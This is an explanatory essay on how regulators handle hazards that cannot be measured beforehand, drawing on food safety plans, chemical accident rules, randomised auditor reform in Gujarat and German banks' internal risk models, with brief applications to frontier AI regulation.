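# Regulating Hazards Whose Harm Cannot Be Measured in Advance

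## Why some harms cannot be measured beforehand, and what a rule can require instead

Much safety regulation relies on measurement. An inspector can weigh a lorry, sample the smoke from a chimney or crash a car into a wall, and compare the result with a legal limit. For some activities, no such measurement is possible until the harm has happened. No test can show whether a bank will survive the next crisis, whether a laboratory will let a virus escape, whether a new medicine will injure one patient in fifty thousand, or whether an aircraft's software contains a fatal error. Governments regulate all of these activities anyway, and they now face the same difficulty with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

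A regulator that cannot measure a harm in advance has to require something other than demonstrated safety. It can set a limit on a substitute measurement, prescribe precautions, or make the firm write and follow its own safety plan. Which of these makes sense depends largely on why the harm cannot be measured.

### Four ways a harm escapes measurement

Some harms are too rare to show up in a test of any practical length. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), a study of American rules on food, chemicals and pollution, gives the example of chemical accidents. No laboratory test can establish that a plant stores and handles its chemicals safely, and a serious accident at any one plant is improbable. A clean record doesn't establish that a plant is safe either, because a plant that has gone 29 years without an explosion may still have one in its thirtieth.

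Other harms can be measured, but the results come too late to inform the decision. Laboratory tests for dangerous bacteria in meat take time, and the meat is perishable, so processors must sometimes ship it before the results arrive.

Harm can also arise from interactions between many actors and parts that would each pass inspection on their own. In April 2010 a well blew out under the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing millions of barrels of oil. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a US National Academies committee report, recounts investigators' criticism that the offshore rules addressed risk factors one at a time and neglected risks from interactions between technology and the people operating it. The report draws on Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that small failures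 happen all the time in complex systems and that safety devices and staff normally cope, but that occasionally two or more failures combine in a way nobody foresaw. There are soon too many possible combinations to test. A system of 100 components has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible triples.

Finally, a test may change the behavior it is meant to measure. Coglianese and Lazer observe that a food plant may keep its work surfaces clean only while an inspector is present. The inspector's finding would then be accurate for that day but might not show how clean the surfaces are the rest of the year. Coglianese and Lazer think inspectors may need to be present almost continuously to check routine practices like this, whereas occasional visits are enough to check for refrigeration equipment, which a firm cannot easily install just for an inspection.

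A hazard can have several of these features at once, and their remedies differ. More trials help when harm is rare, and waiting helps when it is delayed, but neither helps when a plant behaves well only under observation.

### What a clean record can show

For rare harms, simple arithmetic shows how much reassurance a clean record provides. Suppose that each trial (a patient treated, say, or a flight completed) carries the same unknown probability *p* of harm, and that the trials are independent. The chance that one trial passes without harm is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* of them do is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the largest *p* that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5 per cent:

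(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the "rule of three", if a harm has not occurred in *n* trials, 3/*n* is an upper 95 per cent bound on its probability. If the true probability were higher, a clean record would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it for more than 30 trials. Even at 20 trials, the rule gives a bound of 15 per cent, close to the exact figure of 14 per cent.

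If 3,000 trial patients use a medicine and none develops liver failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk is about 3/3,000, or one in 1,000 (the exact figure is 0.000998). If two million people then take the medicine, the trial result is compatible with as many as 2,000 cases among them. A trial of this size would also probably miss a smaller but still serious risk. If the true rate were one in 10,000, there would be no cases in the trial about 74 per cent of the time. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require three million patients with no cases.

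Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to a patient losing a limb or dying. The upper bounds on the risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch thought it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on one such series.

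The bound is also easy to misuse, because it marks a worst case and is not an estimate of the risk. A treatment with 300 clean trials has a bound ten times as high as one with 3,000, though neither has hurt anyone and the less-tested one may well be safer. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such bounds out of caution can backfire when the figures enter later predictions or decisions. They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an explicit statement of what is already known about the risk (a "prior") and updates it with the data. They add that priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting results. After the same 3,000 clean trials, a prior that treats every value of *p* as equally likely yields an average risk of about one in 3,000, while another standard neutral choice, the Jeffreys prior, yields about one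 in 6,000. When no harm has yet been observed, the estimate therefore depends heavily on outside knowledge and judgement.

All of this assumes that the trials resemble real use, but the other obstacles to measurement make that assumption false. A patient who will fall ill in ten years counts as unharmed today. Testing a component alone reveals little about how it behaves with the rest of the system. If a firm changes its conduct for the inspector, the *p* in the formula applies only to inspection days.

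### Measuring something else

When a regulator cannot measure a harm in advance, it can measure something connected with it. Medicine has carefully defined terms for this, set out in the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US medicines regulator and the National Institutes of Health. An endpoint is the precisely defined result that a trial measures to judge benefit or safety. A surrogate endpoint is a result measured in place of how patients feel, function or survive, usually because it appears sooner or is easier to measure. A validated endpoint (in the glossary, a "validated surrogate endpoint") is a surrogate for which there is more than a correlation with a specific benefit: a clear mechanism and clinical data provide strong evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts that benefit.

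These distinctions are also useful outside medicine. The number of bacteria on a carcass is a proxy for illness, much as blood pressure is a proxy for strokes. In both cases, one can ask whether anyone has shown that lowering the proxy reduces the harm.

### Rules that act on outputs, actions or plans

Coglianese and Lazer divide an organisation's activity into planning, acting and output, and sort rules by the stage at which they intervene.

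An outcome-based rule sets a result that the firm must achieve or avoid and leaves the method to the firm. For example, it may require a meat plant to keep *Salmonella* in its products below a stated level. A process-based rule prescribes particular steps, such as procedures, tests, equipment or records. It might require the same plant to use a specified type of refrigeration unit. A management-based rule requires the firm to plan. The plant must analyse where contamination could enter, write a plan to control it and, usually, follow the plan.

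Terminology in this field is inconsistent. Coglianese and Lazer call outcome-based rules "performance-based" and process-based rules "technology-based", while other authors use "process-based" for rules about management. The US pipeline regulator describes its management-based rules as "performance-based", even though they require no particular level of performance.

An inspector can easily verify that a plant has the equipment a rule prescribes, but that equipment may suit some plants badly, and the rule gives all of them little reason to look for anything better. Outcome-based rules leave firms free to find the cheapest effective method, but they work only if somebody can measure the outcome. Management-based rules offer similar freedom without that measurement, but it is hard to judge whether a firm's plan is adequate.

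### Can the regulator measure the output, and are the firms alike?

To choose among the three, Coglianese and Lazer ask whether the regulator can measure the output at reasonable cost, and whether the regulated firms are alike and stable. They interpret both conditions fairly generously. Measuring a closely correlated proxy counts as measuring the output, and so does calculating the output reliably from inputs. For example, a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from what goes into it. Firms count as alike and stable if most have similar operations and their technology changes little over the years.

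The argument is that the choice of rule depends on what research, monitoring and enforcement cost. If they cost nothing, any kind of rule would work, since the government could write an infinitely detailed technical code and revise it daily. In practice, its resources are limited. An outcome-based rule is workable when the output is cheap to measure. When firms are alike and stable, the regulator can identify one good method and prescribe it to all of them.

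Suppose the regulator cannot measure the outcome and the firms differ widely. An outcome-based rule is then impractical because the regulator cannot tell who has complied, and a prescribed method will be wrong for many firms and soon out of date for others. Even among fruit juice processors, the US Food and Drug Administration found that no two used the same ingredients, technique and premises. But firms still know far more than the regulator about how their own operations might go wrong, and a management-based rule requires them to use that knowledge.

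The case for a management-based rule is largely an argument by elimination. There are good reasons to expect the alternatives to fail, but much weaker reasons to expect a management-based rule to succeed. Coglianese and Lazer concede that the benefits are only potential, and there is little measured evidence of how well such rules work. Success depends on whether the regulator can get firms to plan seriously and then carry out their plans.

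Coglianese and Lazer's model of a firm's incentives shows how a rule that enforces plans without also requiring firms to make them can leave a firm knowing less about its own hazards than it would with no rule. Suppose planning has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a way to save $1 million, and otherwise reveals nothing of value. The expected payoff is $100,000, so the firm will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will uncover a hazard costing $2 million to fix, and a regulator forces firms to act on whatever they find. The expected payoff becomes $100,000 minus $200,000, a loss of $100,000 before the cost of planning, so the firm will choose not to plan. Coglianese and Lazer suspect that in most cases neither planning nor follow-through pays for itself, so the regulator has to enforce both.

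They end by warning that the conditions that make other kinds of rule unworkable also tend to make good management, which their own proposal relies on, hard to recognise. If firms are too varied for a standard method, they are probably also too varied for an inspector to judge their plans against a standard one. If nobody can measure the output, a plan's failure will show only when the disaster it was supposed to prevent happens. And a firm's expertise makes it best able both to find its hidden hazards and to keep them hidden.

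Coglianese has since applied the framework to AI with the computer scientist Colton Crum. Their *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) argues that AI systems vary too much in construction, training and use, and change too quickly, for fixed design standards or uniform performance tests. It makes an exception for narrow uses such as a car's AI-assisted brakes, which can take the same test as any other brakes. Similarly, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that regulators could set minimum standards where objective measurement is possible, as in reading medical scans, but that most human activities have no agreed measures of performance. The paper suggests that an AI system should do at least as well as a human in the same situation. Applying that standard seems to require the same missing measures, although the paper predicts that some usable ones will emerge in the longer term.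 *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) includes setting risk criteria, the standards for judging how significant and how acceptable a risk is, among the steps with unresolved problems.

On these answers general-purpose AI falls where Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based rules. Their warning about judging good management applies there too.

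### The National Academies' grid

The 2018 National Academies committee wanted to drop labels such as "prescriptive" and "performance-based". *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of its report, instead classifies rules by whether they command means (something to do) or ends (something to achieve or avoid), and by whether they are "micro", aimed at one contributor to the risk, or "macro", aimed at the ultimate problem.

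| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Install a particular type of valve | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit |
| **Macro** | Establish and carry out a safety management programme | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

Process-based rules belong in the micro-means cell and management-based rules in the macro-means cell. The grid's main addition is to divide outcome-based rules into two kinds. The first kind limits something measurable, such as emissions. Sulphur dioxide can be measured every day, so a regulator can enforce a limit long before anyone is seriously harmed. The second kind imposes a duty to prevent the catastrophe itself, but a breach may become visible only when the catastrophe happens.

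Legal liability fits in the macro-ends cell. The law prescribes no precautions but makes the firm pay if harm occurs, as American statutes do for offshore oil spills. The committee doubts that liability is enough for catastrophes, although it seems to suit hazards that cannot be measured in advance and does change behaviour, as when building staff put out wet-floor signs. Firms may underestimate their exposure because they believe that no accident will happen, the gains from misconduct may exceed the eventual penalty, and bankruptcy and insurance limit what a firm pays. That limit matters most for the largest disasters, since a company worth $1 billion stands to lose about as much from a $2 billion accident as from a $200 billion one.

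Coglianese sat on the committee, so the close match between the grid and the earlier framework is not independent evidence for either. The committee also found that claims about the merits of different kinds of rule are too often anecdotal.

Regulators could set limits on precursor events, the near misses and small failures that may signal a larger accident. These events are far more common than disasters, but the National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, the report's closing chapter, says that data on them may correlate too weakly with major accidents to support enforceable targets. Norway's offshore regulator, for example, computes an index of major-accident risk by weighting the safety data it collects, and the index suggested that the risk had fallen by about half in a decade. Major accidents are so infrequent that nobody could check whether this was true, so the index is what medical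 researchers would call an unvalidated surrogate endpoint. Even if the fall was real, the Transportation Research Board committee could not tell how much of it to attribute to Norway's management-based rules.

The absence of disasters is not a reliable guide to safety either. Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, many observers presumed that the American offshore rules were working well. Weeks before the explosion, President Obama had said that new technology had made drilling significantly safer.

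Precursor events are still useful for learning. The committee expects data on them to help regulators monitor the effects of their rules and help firms assess their own programmes. Issues in Science and Technology's *Flirting with Disaster* goes further. It calls precursors inexpensive opportunities to learn and argues that high-hazard industries have no excuse for ignoring them. This is compatible with the committee's doubts about targets if regulators keep learning separate from punishment, because a legal limit on near misses would reward any firm that stopped reporting them. The US offshore regulator has set up a voluntary and confidential system for reporting near misses.

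## Food, chemicals and pollution: rules that require a safety plan

Management-based rules are easiest to evaluate where at least some of the results can be counted. A laboratory can count *Salmonella* in chicken, and a factory can add up the pounds of toxic chemicals it releases, but large chemical accidents are too rare to evaluate the rules this way. American regulators have required safety plans in all three areas, and the evidence that the plans work is much better for pollution than for accidents.

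### How HACCP works

For most of the twentieth century, federal inspectors checked American meat by looking at and smelling carcasses. This "poke and sniff" method cannot detect bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) required meat and poultry plants to adopt a planning system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) imposed similar rules on seafood and, later, fruit juice.

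Under HACCP, as Coglianese and Lazer describe it, a plant begins with a flow chart of everything that happens to the food after it arrives. For each stage, staff consider what could contaminate the food and how likely that is. They then identify the critical control points, the stages where the plant can eliminate a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. In a plant that cooks chicken, the oven would be an obvious control point. For each point, the plant sets a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and writes down how and how often staff will check it.

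The plan must also cover what the plant will do when a check fails. If the oven runs too cool, the plant has to find and remove the cause, confirm that the oven is back under control, take steps to prevent a repeat and keep the undercooked chicken off the market. The plant must also evaluate whether the plan as a whole is working and keep records that inspectors can examine.

The plant chooses its own limits and methods. The FDA publishes suggested limits for seafood, but a processor may use others if it can show scientifically that they are adequate. Neither American agency approves plans in advance, but Canada requires fish processors to have theirs approved. Coglianese and Lazer attribute this difference to the FDA's tighter resources.

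### Most early plans were defective

Coglianese and Lazer cite reports on the programme's first years by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The FDA visited each fish processor only once a year and looked at a single product line. During about half of these visits the line wasn't running, so the inspector could review only paperwork. Three years into the programme, most fish processors' plans still did not comply with the rule.

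Although the USDA keeps inspectors in every meat plant it oversees, it found significant violations in 44 of the 47 plants it reviewed in depth in 2000–01, slightly under 1 per cent of the total. In 42 cases the hazard analysis was incomplete. This is a serious defect because the rest of the plan depends on that analysis, and a plant is unlikely to control a hazard it never listed. The inspectors on site were poorly placed to catch it because they could evaluate whether a plant carried out its plan, but not whether the plan was adequate. Officials at the two largest inspection offices thought that reviewing all the plans in their areas would take up to five more years.

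A plant with a defective plan may still produce cleaner meat than it did with no plan. In USDA sampling, *Salmonella* fell by roughly 10 to 60 per cent after HACCP took effect, depending on the product. The combined incidence of illness from seven major foodborne bacteria also fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001.

These before-and-after figures are encouraging, but they can't show whether HACCP caused the improvement. The USDA rule applied to the whole meat industry within a few years, which left no similar group of American plants to compare against. The illness figures are weaker evidence than the *Salmonella* samples, because people also catch these infections from food that the rules did not cover. There is even less evidence for seafood, where the FDA found better sanitary practices after HACCP but did not track bacteria in the same way.

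### Plans that nobody has to carry out

Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act is a lighter version of the same idea. It makes firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals trace how those chemicals move through their plants and write a plan to use less. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the firm does not have to carry it out. The plan also stays confidential, so neighbours and campaigners cannot use it to put pressure on the firm. The hope is that managers who have to look for savings will find some they want to make.

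Massachusetts credits the law with at least part of a 41 per cent fall in toxic chemical use between 1990 and 1999, and of an 87 per cent fall in emissions. But Coglianese and Lazer note that many New England states without comparable programmes also cut emissions by more than the national average.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) offers a better comparison. During the 1990s, 14 states adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals while others did not. Bennear followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country and compared changes at plants that had to plan with changes at those that did not. Plants under planning rules had larger falls in the total pounds of toxic chemicals they released and were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source.

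This design accounts for national trends, which affect both groups. It is less able to account for other ways the 14 states may have differed, such as how hard their regulators pressed polluters. Total pounds is also a crude measure of harm, since a pound of a mild irritant counts the same as a pound of something deadly. Plants will probably find the cheapest reductions in their first round of planning, so a larger fall after a law takes effect doesn't mean that they keep improving faster than other plants. Even so, Bennear's study is considerably stronger evidence than the HACCP figures that mandatory planning can change what a plant does.

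### Chemical accidents are too rare to settle the question

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. In 1990, after this and later accidents, Congress required two sets of rules. One is the Process Safety Management standard, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 1992 to protect workers. It requires a firm to analyse what could go wrong in each process that uses highly hazardous chemicals, identify ways to reduce the danger, and write operating procedures for normal running and emergencies. The firm must certify the procedures every year and audit its compliance every three years.

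The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed in 1996 with its Risk Management Program, meant to protect people outside the plant. It has many of the same elements, but a firm must also estimate the effects of a worst-case release, report its accident history and send EPA a summary of its plan. The requirements are lightest for processes with no recent harmful releases and no homes, schools or similar places within reach of a worst-case release.

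OSHA forecast that its standard would reduce the risk by 80 per cent in years six to ten, preventing 264 deaths a year. Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott (2006) quote this forecast in *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process Risks*, but found little sign of such a reduction. Accident reports to EPA for 1995 to 1999 showed no statistically significant trend, and European data gave no evidence that similar rules had reduced the rate of major accidents.

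The American figures are a poor test, though. EPA's rule did not take full effect until 1999, and OSHA's forecast covered roughly 1998 to 2002. Coglianese and Lazer cite a more favourable figure, a 40 per cent fall in the chemical industry's damage claims between 1987 and 1997, but it is also a poor test because that period began five years before OSHA issued its standard.

Rosenthal and colleagues considered two explanations for the disappointing record. Either good management does not prevent major accidents as well as regulators had assumed, or the rules had failed to produce good management. They favoured the second. Testing that explanation would require a way to tell an effective safety system from an ineffective one before an accident, and they thought that neither EPA nor the European Union had written requirements that made this possible. Because major accidents were rare, it was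 also hard to check whether any proposed survey or audit predicted them.

Accident histories can still help regulators decide which facilities to examine. *Drivers of accident preparedness and safety*, a study of some 15,000 American chemical facilities, found more accidents at more hazardous sites and at those whose parent companies had more debt relative to equity. But EPA's rule covered all the facilities in the data, so the study could not compare them with facilities outside the rule.

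### EPA changes its mind about the same evidence

EPA has rewritten its accident rule repeatedly since 2017. That year it required some plants to analyse whether safer technologies were practicable, and added third-party audits. In 2019 it dropped most of the new accident-prevention requirements. In 2024 it restored many of them and also required some refineries and chemical plants to adopt at least one practicable safeguard. In February 2026 it proposed to undo much of this. In *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*, Minovi (2026) compares the process to a never-ending game of ping pong. Minovi has campaigned for stronger rules and testified against the proposal.

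EPA's proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), describes how the agency has interpreted the accident record in New Jersey, which has its own safer-technology rules. In 2019 EPA found that accident rates in places with such rules were no lower than the national rate, and concluded that a national requirement would probably not work. By 2022 it had decided that New Jersey had too few accidents in the relevant industries, between zero and two a year, to support any conclusion, and it relied on case studies and expert judgement instead. EPA now cites the lack of data as a reason to remove the requirement.

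The 2022 view of the statistics seems right. Suppose that a state would average one accident a year without a rule, that the rule halves this, and that accidents occur independently. With the rule, the state should expect 2.5 accidents over five years instead of five, but it would still have five or more about 11 per cent of the time by chance. If the rule had no effect, the state would have two or fewer about 12 per cent of the time. Five years of records could therefore easily mislead regulators about whether the rule works. With so little data, the decision depends mostly on who bears the burden of proof, and EPA has shifted that burden to those who want the requirement.

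EPA also argues that existing plans are working, because reported accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. It describes these totals in one place as covering all regulated facilities and in another as covering only the most strictly regulated group, so one description is probably wrong. If they cover all facilities, the rate fell from about 12 to 7 accidents per 1,000 facilities. That is a substantial improvement, but this is another before-and-after comparison, which can't show that the plans caused the drop. The number of frequent, small accidents may also be a poor guide to the chance of a catastrophe.

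EPA's cost argument has a related weakness. The agency calculates that the duty to adopt safeguards would cost about $169 million a year, while accidents at the affected plants cost an average of about $278 million a year from 2014 to 2023. The duty would therefore have to prevent at least 60 per cent of accident costs to pay for itself. But one very large accident could change the average considerably. Among 43 refineries that use highly toxic hydrofluoric acid, for example, six accounted for 89 per cent of the accident costs over the decade. EPA infers that most of these refineries manage the risk effectively. That may be true, but serious accidents are rare, so low losses over one decade are weak evidence for it.

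The 2024 rule requires an outside audit after one reportable accident. EPA has proposed either abolishing this requirement or requiring an audit only after two accidents in five years, with the two-accident requirement ending after ten years. In August 2026, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

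### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Outside auditors can make up for a regulator's shortage of inspectors, but only if they report what they find. Coglianese and Lazer warned that an auditor whom the firm selects and pays has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters is a two-year randomised experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

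Since 1996, rules in Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. As safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their licences for false reports. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking the measurements properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

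The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes together:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
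- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these rechecks earned more (52,500 rupees, against 35,000 for the least accurate).

The researchers also rechecked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the researchers found 59 per cent over it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent were just under the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely indicated compliance.

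The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Incentives appear to have mattered more than the auditors' competence or character, because auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations under the new one.

The plants also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. J-PAL, the research network that carried out the study, puts the fall at 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants. The proportion of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an honest report posed less risk to plants just over it. The 0.21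 estimate is sensitive to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had some effect of its own. The researchers doubt that the changes would work well separately. Rechecks give auditors only weak incentives if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and a higher fee achieves little if nobody checks the work.

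The rechecks are probably the hardest part to copy for rare hazards. A second team can check a chimney reading by measuring again ten days later, but an auditor's approval of a chemical plant's hazard analysis is harder to verify. Regulators could still assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund for audits of safety plans, including those of AI developers, because neither practice depends on such measurements. However, the experiment did not test these practices without rechecks.

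In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors to plants at random across the state, using software so that neither the plant nor the regulator can choose the auditor. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment, the state also adopted fixed fees.

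## Bank capital rules based on banks' own risk models

In Gujarat, polluting plants chose and paid the people who measured their emissions. Bank regulators have gone further and, since 2007, have let many large banks estimate the risk of their own loans. A bank that reports less risk needs less capital. Germany introduced this system in stages, which gave researchers an unusually good chance to check the banks' estimates against how the loans later performed.

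### From fixed weights to banks' own estimates

A bank funds its lending partly with money it owes to depositors and other creditors, and partly with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and past profits. Capital absorbs losses. A bank that has funded 100 million of loans with 92 million of deposits and 8 million of capital can lose 8 million before it is unable to repay its depositors in full. Regulators want banks to have enough capital to survive the next crisis, but nobody can measure in advance how bad that crisis will be, so they set a minimum ratio of capital to assets and adjust it for risk.

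The international standards come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, and take effect when countries write them into law. The first, Basel I (1988), sorted assets into a few broad groups and gave each group a fixed risk weight between 0 and 100 per cent. A bank multiplied each asset by its weight, added up the results and needed capital of at least 8 per cent of the total. Loans to companies had a weight of 100 per cent, so a loan of 100 million required 8 million of capital however likely the borrower was to repay. This made lending to safer companies relatively unattractive, because it earned less interest but required the same capital.

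Basel II, which the committee published in 2004, was meant to fix this. It let a bank choose between a standard approach, much like the old one, and a model-based approach. Under the model-based approach, the bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and the regulators' formula converts that estimate into a risk weight. In the "foundation" version, regulators supply the formula's other inputs, such as the share of a loan that the bank loses when a borrower defaults. In the "advanced" version, the bank estimates those too.

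### What a lower estimate saves

The formula works out how many borrowers would default in a very bad year. If *PD* is the reported probability of default, the default rate in that year is

*D* = *N*[(*G*(*PD*) + √*R* × *G*(0.999)) / √(1 − *R*)]

Here *N* is the cumulative normal distribution, *G* is its inverse, and *R* measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. The regulators set *R*, which is about 0.19 when *PD* is 1 per cent and 0.21 when it is 0.5 per cent. The 0.999 means that, if the model is right, only one year in a thousand would be worse than the one the formula assumes. The formula then subtracts *PD*, because banks are supposed to cover ordinary losses in other ways. It multiplies the remainder by the share of the loan lost on default and adjusts for the length of the loan.

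The table applies this to a loan of 100 million to a large company. The risk weights, from the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), assume a loss of 45 per cent of the loan on default and a remaining term of two and a half years.

| Reported probability of default | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss beyond the ordinary level, as a share of the loan | 5.86% | 4.17% |
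| Adjustment for length of loan | × 1.26 | × 1.33 |
| Risk weight | 92.32% | 69.61% |
| Capital required (8% of the weighted loan) | 7.39 million | 5.57 million |

Halving the estimate therefore saves 1.82 million of capital, about a quarter. For a riskier borrower, the same cut of half a percentage point, from 3 to 2.5 per cent, saves only about 0.5 million.

A supervisor would find it hard to show that a bank's estimate of default risk was too low. Suppose a bank has 200 borrowers who each have a 1 per cent chance of default in a year, but it reports 0.5 per cent. By its own estimate, it should have one default a year. If defaults are independent, it will have one or none in about 40 per cent of years, which is consistent with that estimate. Even if the true chance were 0.5 per cent, the bank would have two or more defaults in about 26 per cent of years, so one such year would not prove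 the estimate too low. In practice, defaults cluster in recessions, which makes a few good years even less informative.

### The same borrower under both sets of rules

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) avoids this problem by pooling loans from many banks, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, only 45 applied to use the model-based approach, but they made about half of the loans.

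These banks switched one portfolio at a time, in an order they had agreed with the supervisor several years ahead. Before approving a model, the supervisor required evidence that the bank had used it internally for at least three years and that it neither overpredicted nor underpredicted defaults. A bank could not choose individual loans to switch or return a portfolio to the old approach. From 2008 to 2012, the banks therefore had some loans under each approach. They reported default probabilities for all of them, but the estimates affected capital only for the portfolios that had switched.

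The average reported probability of default was 1.8 per cent for loans under the model-based approach and 2.6 per cent for the rest. But the model-based loans actually defaulted more often, at a rate of 2.1 to 3.0 per cent depending on the year, compared with 1.9 to 2.6 per cent for the others.

The two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, one that had switched the relevant portfolio and one still waiting for approval. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default in the next year. Collateral can't explain a difference between their estimates, because it reduces the loss from a default, not the chance of one. In these and simpler comparisons, estimates were 22 to 45 per cent lower when they were used to set capital requirements.

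Behn and colleagues conclude that the estimates used for regulation underpredicted defaults by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, a large error when only 2 or 3 per cent of borrowers default in a year. The model-based estimates were too low in every year of the study, including the recovery, so the error doesn't seem to be just a failure to foresee the financial crisis.

The average risk weight was 49 per cent for model-based loans and 62 per cent for the others, though the banks lost about as much on both. The Basel Committee had intended some reduction in risk weights, and calibrated the formula to reward banks for adopting it. But the reward was supposed to accompany better measurement of risk, and here the measurement got worse.

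The errors were also concentrated among borrowers that already looked safe, where, as the worked example shows, lowering the estimate saves the most capital. Among companies with below-median estimates, the model-based approach underpredicted defaults by about 1 percentage point more than the standard approach did. Among companies above the median, the difference was not statistically significant. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022), the version published in the Journal of Finance, also reports that banks with more to gain understated their risk more.

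### Did the banks know?

The interest rate a bank charges can show how risky it thinks a borrower is, apart from what it tells its supervisor. A bank should be willing to charge less for a loan it believes is safer, but the German banks charged about 0.9 percentage points more on average for the model-based loans. The rates were also higher when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company in the same year. They interpret this as a sign that the banks knew about the extra risk and priced it in, while reporting a lower risk figure to the regulator.

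I would treat this as suggestive.

The evidence has two weaknesses. First, the credit register does not record interest rates, so the researchers inferred them from repayment patterns and companies' total interest payments, which they could do for only a small subset of loans. Second, the 0.9-point difference is larger than default risk alone would justify. If a bank loses 45 per cent of a loan on default, an extra percentage point of default risk costs it about 0.45 points a year, half of that difference. The rest must reflect something else, such as a premium for bearing risk, longer loans, weaker collateral or a lack of competition.

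Behn and colleagues consider the last of these, that banks may have been able to charge more because they had more market power in the portfolios they switched first, which were the ones they knew best. But market power across a whole portfolio would not explain why the underprediction was concentrated among its safest-looking borrowers. That pattern persisted when they controlled for all differences between a bank's two pools of loans in a given year.

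The banks may instead have been honest but stuck with poor models. Supervisors discouraged frequent departures from an approved model, so loan officers might have set interest rates using newer information that the model left out. Behn and colleagues reply that banks did worse when they had more freedom. Risk weights were lower under the advanced version than under the foundation version in every year but one, yet banks lost more on the advanced-version loans in every year. But this compares averages, and banks chose which version to use. The extra freedom was also in estimating the size of losses, so a rigid model of default probabilities could still have contributed to the problem.

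Deliberate understatement is the most likely explanation for these results, mainly because the errors follow the savings in capital so closely. The interest rates add some support, but they can't show who in a bank knew what.

### Limits that do not depend on the banks' models

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the Basel Committee kept the model-based approach but added two limits that do not depend on a bank's own estimate of its risk. The leverage ratio requires a bank to have high-quality ("Tier 1") capital of at least 3 per cent of its total exposures, without weighting them by risk. The output floor, agreed in 2017, stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 per cent of what the standard approach would give. The 2017 agreement also barred banks from using the advanced version for loans to large companies.

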